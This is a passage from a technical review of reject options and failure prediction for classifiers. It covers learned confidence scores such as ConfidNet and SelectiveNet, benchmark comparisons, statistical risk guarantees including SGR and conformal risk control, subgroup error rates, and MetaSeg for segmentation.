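| Probabilities of 8, 3 and 5 | True-class probability | Output |
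|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.55 | Right, as guaranteed |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40 | Right |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.40 | Wrong |
| 0.30, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.30 | Wrong, as guaranteed |

With 100 classes, a true-class probability between 1% and 50% can belong to either a correct output or an error. Corbière and colleagues found that the two hardly overlapped in this range in practice, and suggest that this is because deep networks are overconfident. The separation is less impressive than it looks, because computing the true-class probability requires the right answer. Corbière and colleagues also tried dividing this probability by MSP, which gives exactly 1 for every correct output and less than 1 for every error. The usefulness of either target depends on how well a network can estimate it without the right answer.

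ConfidNet makes this estimate in two stages. In the first, the classifier stays fixed, and ConfidNet reads the features from its second-to-last layer. Five further layers turn these into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average squared difference between that number and the true-class probability on the training images:

loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (ĉᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here ĉᵢ is ConfidNet's output for image i and cᵢ is the true-class probability. The second stage gives ConfidNet its own copy of the feature-extraction layers and trains that copy too. The original classifier's layers stay the same, so its labels don't change.

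The table compares ConfidNet with MSP on the same classifiers. The last two columns give the share of errors that each score accepts at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct outputs.

| Images | Failure AUROC, MSP | Failure AUROC, ConfidNet | Errors accepted, MSP | Errors accepted, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.971 | 0.978 | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| House numbers | 0.932 | 0.934 | 31.3% | 28.6% |
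| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 47.5% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 67.9% | 63.0% |

ConfidNet did better every time, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout also reached 0.921 without a failure predictor.

Corbière and colleagues compared the two training targets by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, averaged over all detection probabilities. On CIFAR-10, MSP scored 45.4%, a predictor trained on right/wrong labels scored 48.0%, and ConfidNet, which is trained on the true-class probability, scored 49.9%. Training on right/wrong labels therefore achieved more than half of ConfidNet's gain over MSP. They suggest that the true-class probability helps because it also shows how close the classifier came to an error, or to the right answer.

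ConfidNet's advantage over the plain target must come from the shortage of data, because with unlimited data the plain target would be the better choice. A predictor trained on right/wrong labels would then learn the true chance that each label is right, which is the quantity Chow's rule uses. A predictor trained with ConfidNet's loss would learn the average true-class probability, which can rank inputs differently. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are accurate, and it gives one image 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 and another 0.58, 0.42 and 0. The average true-class probability is 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.44 for the first image and 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.51 for the second. An ideal ConfidNet would therefore score the second image higher, although its label is less likely to be right.

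### Too few errors to learn from

A failure predictor needs examples of errors, but a classifier makes few on its own training data. If a classifier labels 99.9% of 50,000 training images correctly, the predictor has only 50 errors to learn from, even if the classifier gets 5% of new images wrong. The classifier's correct outputs on training images are also unrepresentative, because it is more confident about images it has already seen. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, set an MSP threshold that accepted 90% of a network's training images but only 76% of the test images.

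Training on held-out images solves the second problem but not always the first. Corbière and colleagues set aside 10% of the images and trained ConfidNet only on those. The table gives the average precision.

| Images and classifier | MSP | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 37.7% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 35.1% | 43.9% | 34.2% |
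| House numbers | 48.2% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 73.9% |

On both kinds of digits, the predictor trained on held-out images was worse than MSP. The digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate, so 6,000 held-out images would have contained fewer than 180 errors. The CIFAR-100 classifier was 96% accurate on its training images but 66% accurate on held-out ones, so the held-out tenth of the images contained almost as many errors as the other nine tenths. A larger held-out set would contain more errors, but it would leave fewer images for training the classifier and probably make it less accurate.

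Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, argues that the imbalance biases ConfidNet's scores towards those of correct outputs. His version of the loss has separate penalties for high scores on errors and low scores on correct outputs. He also changed how the classifier was trained. With an ordinary classifier, the original target raised failure AUROC over MSP from 0.892 to 0.929 on CIFAR-10, a much larger gain than Corbière and colleagues had found with a different network. On pictures of clothing, AUROC rose only from 0.918 to 0.919, and average precision fell slightly. The new classifier and loss together improved AUROC further on these two data sets, but did slightly worse than ConfidNet's approach on the other two.

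### Learning to predict and reject together

SelectiveNet trains the rejection rule as part of the classifier. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten. Similarly, a network that will reject a fifth of its inputs does not need to learn to classify that fifth.

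The network has a shared body and three output branches, called heads. The prediction head gives the class probabilities, and the selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1 that says how far to accept the input. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. With a target coverage of c, the training loss is

½ [ Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + 32 · max(0, c − ḡ)² ] + ½ · (average loss of the auxiliary head)

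Here ℓᵢ is the prediction head's loss on image i and ḡ is the average of g. The first term weights each image's loss by how strongly the network accepts that image. On its own, this would reward accepting only a few easy images, so the second term penalises coverage below the target. If the target is 80% and coverage is 70%, the penalty inside the brackets is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. The auxiliary head trains the shared body on every image. Without it, the network's choice of which images to accept would become fixed before it had learned useful features, and it would overfit to the wrong images.

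After training, the designer sets the threshold on g using held-out images, which don't need labels. The method uses a separate network for each target coverage, though this may make little difference. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 90% coverage had a selective risk of 0.79% when its threshold was set for 80% coverage, compared with 0.86% for the network trained for 80%. It did clearly worse than the network trained for the target coverage only at 70% (0.51% compared with 0.32%).

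Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, added an abstain class to the ordinary ones and treated classification as betting on a horse race. The network divides its money among the classes and can keep some of it by putting it on the abstain class. A winning bet pays o times the stake, where o is between 1 and the number of classes. The loss for one image is

−ln(p_true + p_abstain / o)

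so money on the abstain class always earns partial credit. Suppose o is 2 and the most likely class has a true probability of 0.9. The average loss is lowest when the network puts 0.8 on that class and 0.2 on abstaining. At a true probability of 0.6, the best split is 0.2 and 0.8, and below 0.5 it is best to abstain completely. The ideal abstain output is therefore twice the chance of an error until it reaches 1, and it ranks inputs as Chow's rule does. With higher payoffs, it can be best to bet on several classes at once, and the ranking may then differ.

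Low payoffs can make training fail. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a payoff below 6.3 learned to abstain on every input unless they were first trained with the ordinary loss for 100 passes through the data.

*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) combines an abstain class with the gradual changes to training labels described earlier. The table gives selective risk on CIFAR-10 for all three methods and for MSP with an ordinary network.

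| Coverage | MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |

Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training made fewer errors even without rejection, which explains part of the improvement. They also detected more of the remaining errors. At 90% coverage, the figures imply a detection probability of 62% for MSP, 68% for Deep Gamblers and 71% for self-adaptive training. The comparison somewhat favours Deep Gamblers, because Liu and colleagues tried 40 payoffs and chose among them using a validation set, but copied MSP's results from the SelectiveNet paper.

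### The rejection score or the training

These gains could come from the learned rejection score or from changes that the new loss makes to the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues favoured the second explanation. They pointed out that the ideal abstain output can be computed from the class probabilities without being learned, and argued that the loss helps by teaching the network better features.

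If so, a designer could train with one of these losses and then use MSP as the score. Feng and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and reported lower selective risk at every coverage they tested. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) included the idea in a much larger comparison. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the best methods at one or more levels of coverage when it used its own selection head, but at none when it used MSP. A variant of SelectiveNet with an extra term in the loss was significantly worse at one or more levels with either score. On balance, the evidence suggests that the gain comes from the training, and it gives little reason to prefer a learned score to MSP.

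### Synthetic errors

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) changes only the training and still uses MSP to reject. It uses images from outside the classes, which are easy to collect, to make up for the lack of training errors. The standard way to use such images, Outlier Exposure, trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. Outlier Exposure made misclassification detection worse, and failure AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.885 to 0.864 for one type of network. It also lowered the confidence of correct outputs, which made them harder to tell from errors.

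OpenMix blends training images with outside images, pixel by pixel, and adds a reject class. A blend of 70% frog and 30% outside image gets the label 0.7 frog and 0.3 reject. These blends are closer than the outside images to the borderline images that the network gets wrong. After training, the system ignores the reject class and takes the highest probability among the ordinary classes.

Zhu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10.

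| Training | Accuracy | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 0.901 |
| Reject class, unblended outside images | 94.0% | 0.912 |
| Blended images, no reject class | 93.8% | 0.871 |
| OpenMix (both) | 95.0% | 0.921 |

A version of OpenMix without the reject class spread the outside part of each blended label evenly over the ordinary classes, as Outlier Exposure does, and this again hurt error detection. Even random noise worked as the outside material, though real photographs worked better. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, OpenMix raised average AUROC from 0.733 to 0.804, a far larger gain than on clean images.

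Zhu and colleagues note that ConfidNet is unsuitable for networks with high training accuracy, so they compared it with OpenMix on an older network, VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.912 for MSP, 0.921 for ConfidNet and 0.936 for OpenMix. AURC fell by half, from 0.0127 for MSP to 0.0063 for OpenMix, but much of that drop came from OpenMix making the classifier itself more accurate. The reported AURC and e-AURC imply that the error rate fell from about 8.8% to 6.1%. On CIFAR-100, OpenMix's AUROC was only 0.003 higher than ConfidNet's.

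A similar method works for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) creates artificial examples, trains the model to keep their features away from those of the real classes, and still uses MSP as the score.

### Comparisons across many data sets

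Trained failure predictors don't consistently beat simple confidence. The broadest evidence comes from Pugnana and colleagues, who compared 18 methods on 44 data sets, 20 of images and 24 of tables. On each data set, all the methods used the same type of network and were tested at seven target coverages between 70% and 99%. To make easy and hard tasks comparable, the researchers divided each method's selective risk by that of always guessing the most common class, and a lower ratio is better.

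| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, average MSP | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| One network, MSP | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The average of ten networks always ranked first, followed by plain MSP. REG, which trains the classifier on half of the training data and a failure predictor on the other half, was among the worst methods. On tasks with more than two classes, its relative error didn't improve as it rejected more inputs. On tasks with two classes, Deep Gamblers had the highest relative error, at 0.615 and 0.564.

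Between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best, depending on the coverage and the type of task. ConfidNet, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers were each significantly worse than the best method at least once, while MSP and self-adaptive training never were. The benchmark used one network design and one split into training and test data for each data set, and it didn't include OpenMix or any text. Its results therefore don't rule out that a trained predictor is the best choice for a particular system.

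Kalita and Singh reviewed the field in 2026 and concluded that elaborate scores have rarely beaten simple ones in careful evaluations, which agrees with the 2025 comparison of 22 scores described earlier. A failure predictor may still help if it has information the classifier lacks, such as the patients' age and sex given to the chest X-ray detectors.

Training prediction and rejection together can also make a model reject a rare class disproportionately, which selective risk does not measure. Pugnana and colleagues found that most methods did this on seven two-class data sets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers did it most. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of SelectiveNet's accepted inputs was 38% of its share of all inputs. If the rarer class is patients with a disease, such a system sends a disproportionate number of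 them to the fallback.

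## Statistical guarantees on the errors that are accepted

A confidence score only ranks outputs, whether it comes from a formula or a trained failure predictor, so someone still has to choose the threshold for accepting them. Suppose a hospital wants at most 1% of accepted readings to be wrong. The obvious method is to try thresholds on a calibration set, which is labelled data kept out of training, and keep the lowest one at which at most 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) explains that this search stops where the measured error rate just meets the limit, so the true rate exceeds the limit about half the time.

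Methods with a statistical guarantee leave a margin for chance. The usual promise is

P(selective risk ≤ r*) ≥ 1 − δ

where r* is the chosen limit and δ is the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. The probability concerns the draw of the calibration set. If 1,000 hospitals each drew a calibration set from the same population and used δ = 5%, on average no more than 50 would end up with a threshold that breaks the limit, and those 50 couldn't tell from their own data. Selective risk here means the true rate in the population, not the rate in the next batch. With a true rate of exactly 1%, about 8% of batches of 100 accepted outputs will still contain three or more errors.

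The guarantee doesn't require a good classifier or a good score, though a poor score lowers coverage. Like any limit on selective risk, it doesn't limit the share of all errors that are accepted. It does require exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and deployment data together wouldn't change their joint distribution. Most proofs make the slightly stronger assumption that all the examples are drawn independently from one population. The system must also stay the same after calibration. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies such a guarantee to a system that checks mathematical answers, and certifies only the complete frozen pipeline.

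### The bound at one threshold

Suppose the designer fixed the threshold in advance, and the rule accepts n calibration outputs, of which k are wrong. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. Any rate above b would make k or fewer errors less likely than δ, so the designer rules those rates out. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit then requires 59 accepted outputs without an error, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and a 1% limit requires 299.

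### The algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv

In practice the designer wants the lowest threshold that meets the limit, and has to search for it. The 2017 method of Geifman and El-Yaniv, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), uses a binary search:

1. Sort the m calibration examples by confidence, and set the threshold at the score of the middle one.
2. Count the accepted outputs and the errors among them.
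3. Compute the binomial bound, with δ divided by the number of search steps, which is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the limit, try a lower threshold, halfway into the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After the last step, return the current threshold and its bound.

They tested SGR on CIFAR-10 with MSP as the score and a network that was 93.5% accurate. They set δ = 0.001, calibrated on 5,000 images (13 steps of binary search), and tested on another 5,000. The last column of the table contains the results of applying their formula to the counts they report.

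| Limit | Selective risk, calibration | Selective risk, test | Coverage, test | Reported bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.6% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 84.7% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 4.54% | 4.86% | 96.0% | 4.91% | 5.8% |

The test risk stayed below all six limits tested, but the reported bounds are too low. In the first row, the rule accepted 3,911 calibration images, of which 31 were misclassified. If the true selective risk were 0.99%, 31 or fewer errors would occur about 12% of the time, far above the permitted probability of 0.001/13. To certify 1% at that coverage, the rule could have accepted at most 17 errors. This doesn't affect the algorithm, but the experiment doesn't show a guaranteed 1% limit at 78.6% coverage with 99.9% confidence.

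Even when the risk limit holds, the rule can also end up accepting few predictions. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, used SGR on a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra. Measured risk stayed below every limit they tried, but the model's first choice was right only 13% of the time, so the rule could accept only a small share of first choices. The right molecule was among the model's top 20 choices 48% of the time. When that counted as correct, the rule accepted up to 87% of spectra, but at a risk limit of 50%.

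### Correcting for the search

*CascadeFilter* (2026) points out that a bound that is valid for one threshold may not be valid for a threshold chosen by its calibration result. Among many thresholds, some will by luck look better on the calibration data than they are, and a search tends to find those. SGR corrects for this with a union bound. If each of 13 tests has at most a δ/13 chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ.

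That argument works for 13 thresholds fixed in advance. In SGR, each step's threshold depends on the results of earlier steps, which depend on the same labels. Two thresholds are possible at the second step, four at the third, and by the end the search could have reached almost any calibration score. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch treats each step's threshold as fixed, which leaves a gap.

Correcting for 13 tests is enough if the designer fixed the candidate thresholds in advance and true selective risk rises whenever the threshold falls. If every test gave the right answer, the search would follow a single path of at most 13 thresholds. If a test wrongly fails a safe threshold, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which are also safe. The search can therefore end at an unsafe threshold only if a test wrongly passes an unsafe threshold on that path.

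But a few very confident errors can make true selective risk higher at a strict threshold than at a looser one, as with the peaks in the DeepGamblers curve described earlier. The search could then reject a safe threshold and move to a stricter, unsafe one. So the sketch doesn't rule out that SGR's guarantee fails, though this argument doesn't show that it does.

A safer correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 5,000 candidates instead of 13 steps, the bound for 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images rises from about 1.5% to 1.8%. The correction closes the gap with only a small increase in the bound, but it is still more cautious than necessary. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) explains that the correction ignores how strongly the results at different thresholds depend on one another. Neighbouring thresholds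 accept nearly the same examples, so if one has unusually few errors by chance, the others usually do too. The study of mathematical answers also describes how to avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one labelled set and certifying it on another, though this leaves fewer labels for each task.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that the selective risk is above the limit. The p-value for rejecting it is the chance of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly at the limit. The designer can either correct for testing multiple thresholds or use fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction.

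Fixed-sequence testing starts with the threshold most likely to be safe, usually a strict one, and works towards looser ones. It tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. To end at an unsafe threshold, the search must wrongly pass the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ. This bound holds even if selective risk does not rise steadily as the threshold loosens, although the search may then stop early and lose coverage. The designer must choose the order without looking at the calibration labels.

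Very strict thresholds accept so few outputs that they can't pass the statistical test even if none of those outputs is wrong. In an ImageNet experiment with 5,000 calibration images and a 15% error limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. They also describe starting the search at several points and dividing δ among them. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) instead lets the search continue through a set number of failures and adjusts the analysis to account for them.

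The reasoning is simpler still if the risk always rises as the threshold loosens. *HyPAC* (2026) and *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) use this to avoid a correction over the candidate thresholds. The silent-failure rate always rises in this way, so limiting that rate avoids the difficulty with SGR's proof.

Brom compared these approaches on models that choose among options written in plain language, such as which department should handle a message. Each of 190 evaluations drew thousands of calibration sets. The obvious method violated the guarantee in 147 evaluations, and Learn then Test violated it in none. Another rule chose the lowest of all thresholds that passed a similar test. On average, it accepted more outputs than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none, but it does not have the same guarantee.

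### Guarantees on an average

*Conformal Risk Control* makes a different promise: the expected loss on the next input is at most α. The expectation averages over calibration sets as well as inputs, so there is no δ. For a reject option, let the loss be 1 if an output is both wrong and accepted, and 0 otherwise. The method then chooses the lowest threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

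where n is the number of calibration examples. The added 1 treats the next input as if it were an accepted error. With 999 examples and α = 1%, the rule may accept at most nine calibration errors. Under exchangeability, the next input is equally likely to occupy any place among the 1,000, which is why a simple count is enough.

This limits the silent-failure rate, not selective risk, which is twice as high at 50% coverage. A limit on the average rate also allows the rate to exceed the limit for some calibration sets. For example, a 1% limit on the average holds if half of all calibration sets lead to a rate of 0.5% and the other half to 1.5%. A high-probability guarantee also limits the average. If a 1% limit holds for 99.9% of calibration sets, the average is at most about 1.1%, even if every accepted output is wrong for the other 0.1% of sets.

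Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk doesn't meet this requirement, because rejecting a correct output raises it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires stability, meaning that the chosen threshold barely changes when one calibration example is left out, and uses it to derive a bound on selective accuracy.

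*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) uses calibration data to give each new input a number E such that the expected value of loss × E is at most 1. To keep the expected loss from accepted outputs at or below α, the system accepts an output only if E is at least 1/α. For an accepted output, αE is at least 1, so the loss is at most α × loss × E, which has an expected value of at most α. The loss can take any value between 0 and 1, so the method can be used to limit squared error, for example.

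The SCoRE method has a second version that limits the average loss per accepted output in a batch, counting a batch with no accepted outputs as zero. In small batches, this average can differ greatly from selective risk. Suppose the system accepts nothing in 80% of batches and one output in the rest, and 5% of those accepted outputs are wrong. The average over all batches is 1%, but selective risk is 5%. The two converge as batches grow.

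*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) applies the idea to systems that return a set of possible classes instead of one label. Choosing the confident inputs first can break exchangeability, because the calibration examples helped to set the threshold and the new input didn't. The paper's SCRC-T method includes the new input's score in the calculation, which it repeats for every input. SCRC-I calculates both of its thresholds once and adds a margin for chance. The margin made the sets only slightly larger on CIFAR-10. With a 10% limit, lowering δ from 10% to 1% increased the average set size from 2.446 classes to 2.460.

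A system can meet any limit on selective risk by rejecting nearly everything. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore guarantees minimum coverage and minimum benefit together with the risk limit. If no pair of thresholds from a list fixed in advance can meet the risk and coverage limits, the method reports the task as infeasible.

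| Method | What it limits | Kind of guarantee | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR | Selective risk | High probability | All future inputs |
| Learn then Test | Selective risk, among others | High probability | All future inputs |
| Conformal risk control | Silent-failure rate | Average | The next input |
| Its stability-based version | Selective risk | Average | The next input |
| SCoRE, single input | Expected loss from accepted outputs | Average | The next input |
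| SCoRE, batch | Loss per accepted output | Average | One batch |
| SCRC-T | Loss on accepted sets of classes | Average | The next input, with recalculation each time |
| SCRC-I | Loss on accepted sets of classes | High probability | All future inputs |
| Joint certificate | Selective risk, coverage and benefit | High probability | All future inputs |

"All future inputs" means all those from the same population as the calibration set. The designer can calibrate once and keep the threshold as long as new inputs come from that population.

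### An audit of the guarantees

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (June 2026), Zhou and Wang tested how often such guarantees hold. They compared thresholds chosen by the obvious method with thresholds that passed a statistical bound with δ = 10% and a correction for every candidate. Each synthetic trial used 200 calibration points and 5,000 test points.

| Error rate before rejection | Limit | Obvious method: coverage | Obvious method: trials over the limit | Exact bound: coverage | Exact bound: trials over the limit |
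|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 84.7% | 49% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 30% | 5% | 40.1% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 16.8% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 98.2% | 9% | 54.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 83.1% | 59% | 48.1% | 0% |

The obvious method exceeded the 5% limit in 49% to 73% of trials. The exact bound never did, but only because it accepted almost no inputs. With more lenient limits, it accepted about half of the inputs in two settings and still never exceeded the limit.

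The sample size explains the near-zero coverage. When none of the k accepted points is an error, the exact bound meets a 10% limit only if 0.9ᵏ is at most the δ used for each test. The table shows how many accepted points are needed with this bound and with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1.

| Correction | δ for each test | Exact bound | Hoeffding's inequality (approximate) |
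|---|---|---|---|
| None, threshold fixed in advance | 0.1 | 22 | 115 |
| 8 steps of a binary search | 0.0125 | 42 | 219 |
| All 200 thresholds | 0.0005 | 73 | 380 |

Hoeffding's inequality needs about 380 accepted points to certify a 10% limit, even if none are errors, so it can't do so with 200 calibration points. It needs this many because it allows for losses that vary as much as possible, whereas right-or-wrong outcomes vary little when errors are rare. The exact binomial bound can certify the same limit with 73 accepted points if none are errors, or 96 if one is. For a 5% limit, it needs to accept at least 149 of the 200 points, with no errors among them.

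Zhou and Wang then used real scores from two tasks: detecting faulty machines by their sound and telling AI-generated images from real photographs. An error was a missed fault or a fake image accepted as real. When they split the data at random, so that exchangeability held, the obvious method exceeded its limit in 20% to 68% of splits for sounds and 34% to 52% for images. The methods with bounds did so in at most 2%. The sound detectors were so weak that these methods rejected almost everything at limits of 20% or less.

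The guarantees failed when the test data came from new groups. In a synthetic experiment with six groups, Zhou and Wang calibrated on three and tested on the other three. With the two tighter bounds, the error exceeded the limit in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with at most 1% when all six groups were in both sets. With a 5% error limit, the failure rate was close to the permitted 10% of trials, but with a 10% error limit, the exact bound failed in 27% of trials. These failures don't contradict the bound's mathematics, because the data no longer met its assumption.

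### What the overall rate hides

A limit on selective risk applies to the population as a whole, and individual groups within it can have much higher error rates. If 90% of accepted outputs come from a group with a 0.5% error rate and 10% from a group with a 5.5% error rate, the overall rate is 1%. If the two groups later become equally common among accepted outputs, the overall rate rises to 3%, even though each group's error rate is the same as before.

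In the image task, the fakes came from seven generators. At the threshold calibrated for a 20% limit on all seven together, the system accepted 0% to 2% of fakes from BigGAN and GLIDE as real, but 23% to 30% of those from Midjourney and VQDM. Whether the limit held on unseen generators depended almost entirely on which ones Zhou and Wang had held out. The exact bound never failed when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. In the sound task, at a 40% limit, the bound failed in 63% of runs that tested on valves, one of the machine types, and in none of the others.

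A reject option can improve overall results while making one group's results worse. This can happen when a classifier has learned a spurious cue that leads to confident errors on a small group.

| | Large group | Small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 120 (12%) |
| Accepted inputs | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Accepted errors | 10 (1.4%) | 25 (50%) | 35 (4.7%) |

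In this invented example, the overall error rate falls from 12% to 4.7%, but the small group's rate rises from 30% to 50% because most of the outputs that the rule rejects there are correct. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to almost 49. A 5% guarantee for the whole population could still hold despite this.

### Repairs and their cost

If the system can tell which group an input belongs to, the designer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that each group then has its own guarantee. A guarantee that covers all the groups at once requires a smaller δ for each group. With ten independently calibrated groups at 95% confidence, the chance that all ten limits hold may be only 60%. Each group also needs enough labels of its own.

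For groups missing from the calibration set, Zhou and Wang tried using the strictest threshold that any known group required. In the synthetic experiment with a 10% limit, this cut the exact bound's failures from 27% of trials to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. On the images, with a 40% limit, coverage fell from 70% to 3%. Coverage fell because the hardest known group sets the threshold for everyone, and each group has fewer calibration points than the whole set. With the same change, the obvious method still exceeded the limit in at least 20% of trials. There is still no guarantee for an unseen group, which may be harder than any known one.

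A known change in the mix of inputs is easier to handle. Suppose scans from a portable machine make up 100 of 1,000 calibration scans but will make up half of the scans in use. The designer can keep all 100 portable scans and a random 100 of the other 900. These 200 scans match the new mix, so the ordinary bounds apply again if scans of each kind haven't changed. But the smaller sample gives a looser bound. If the rule accepts every scan and the classifier makes no errors, the 95% bound on the error rate for a fixed threshold rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. With a real classifier, a looser bound means a stricter threshold and lower coverage.

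Weighting wastes fewer labels because the designer keeps all 1,000 scans, counting each portable scan five times and each of the others 0.56 times. By a common rule of thumb, the weighted set provides about as much information as 360 unweighted examples. Bai and Jin extend their method to shifts of this kind, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers doesn't. The method requires correct weights, which the designer may have to estimate in practice.

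When nobody knows how conditions have changed, the designer needs new labels. Brom calibrated the commercial model Jev on English requests to a voice assistant, with a guarantee of 95% accuracy on accepted outputs. The guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language versions. A guarantee calibrated on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing mistakes. On two further sets of about 3,000 items each, the guarantee failed in two of six cases for methods with a statistical bound, including Learn then Test. In an experiment where conditions changed and the model got worse over time, the guarantee held most often when the threshold was retested in every time window.

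## Wrong segments and wrong boxes in images

The guarantees in the previous section mostly concern systems that return one output for each input. A system that interprets a street scene returns many outputs for one photograph, and some can be right while others are wrong. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel, and a segment is a connected area of pixels with the same class. In object detection, the network draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a score.

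In segmentation, the smallest error is a single mislabeled pixel, often at the edge of an object. A larger error is a segment for an object that isn't there, such as a "person" where there is only a post. In object detection, a box can have the right class but the wrong position. Both segmentation and detection networks can miss an object completely.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted region matches the true one:

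IoU = area the two regions share / total area they cover

Suppose the true box is 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 50 pixels and cover 150 in total, so the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. With a shift of 3 pixels, it would be 70/130, or 0.54. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5, so the box shifted by 5 pixels is an error, while the one shifted by 3 is correct if its class is right.

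Work on segments often uses a more lenient rule. In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019) count a predicted segment as false only if its IoU is zero, meaning it doesn't overlap any true region of the same class. A segment that covers only a pedestrian's foot is therefore not counted as false, even though its IoU is low.

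### MetaSeg

Rottmann and colleagues describe MetaSeg, a failure predictor that assesses each segment separately:

1. For every pixel, it measures how uncertain the network's class probabilities are, using entropy and the margin between the top two classes.
2. It averages these values over each predicted segment.
3. It adds features of size and shape, such as the segment's area divided by the length of its boundary. Wrong segments often have ragged outlines, which makes this ratio low.
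4. On images with known answers, it trains a logistic regression to predict whether a segment's IoU is zero, and a linear regression to predict the IoU itself.

The table gives results for two networks on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs of German streets. Accuracy and AUROC measure how well the first prediction does, and R² measures the second. R² is the share of the variation in IoU that the predictions explain.

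| Network | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception65 | Accept every segment | 74.9% | – | – |
| Xception65 | Average entropy only | 76.3% | 0.779 | 0.490 |
| Xception65 | MetaSeg | 81.9% | 0.877 | 0.750 |
| MobilenetV2 | Accept every segment | 58.2% | – | – |
| MobilenetV2 | Average entropy only | 68.6% | 0.767 | 0.491 |
| MobilenetV2 | MetaSeg | 78.9% | 0.868 | 0.815 |

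About a quarter of the segments Xception65 predicted, and 42% of those MobilenetV2 predicted, matched nothing in the scene. For Xception65, using entropy alone was hardly more accurate than accepting every segment.

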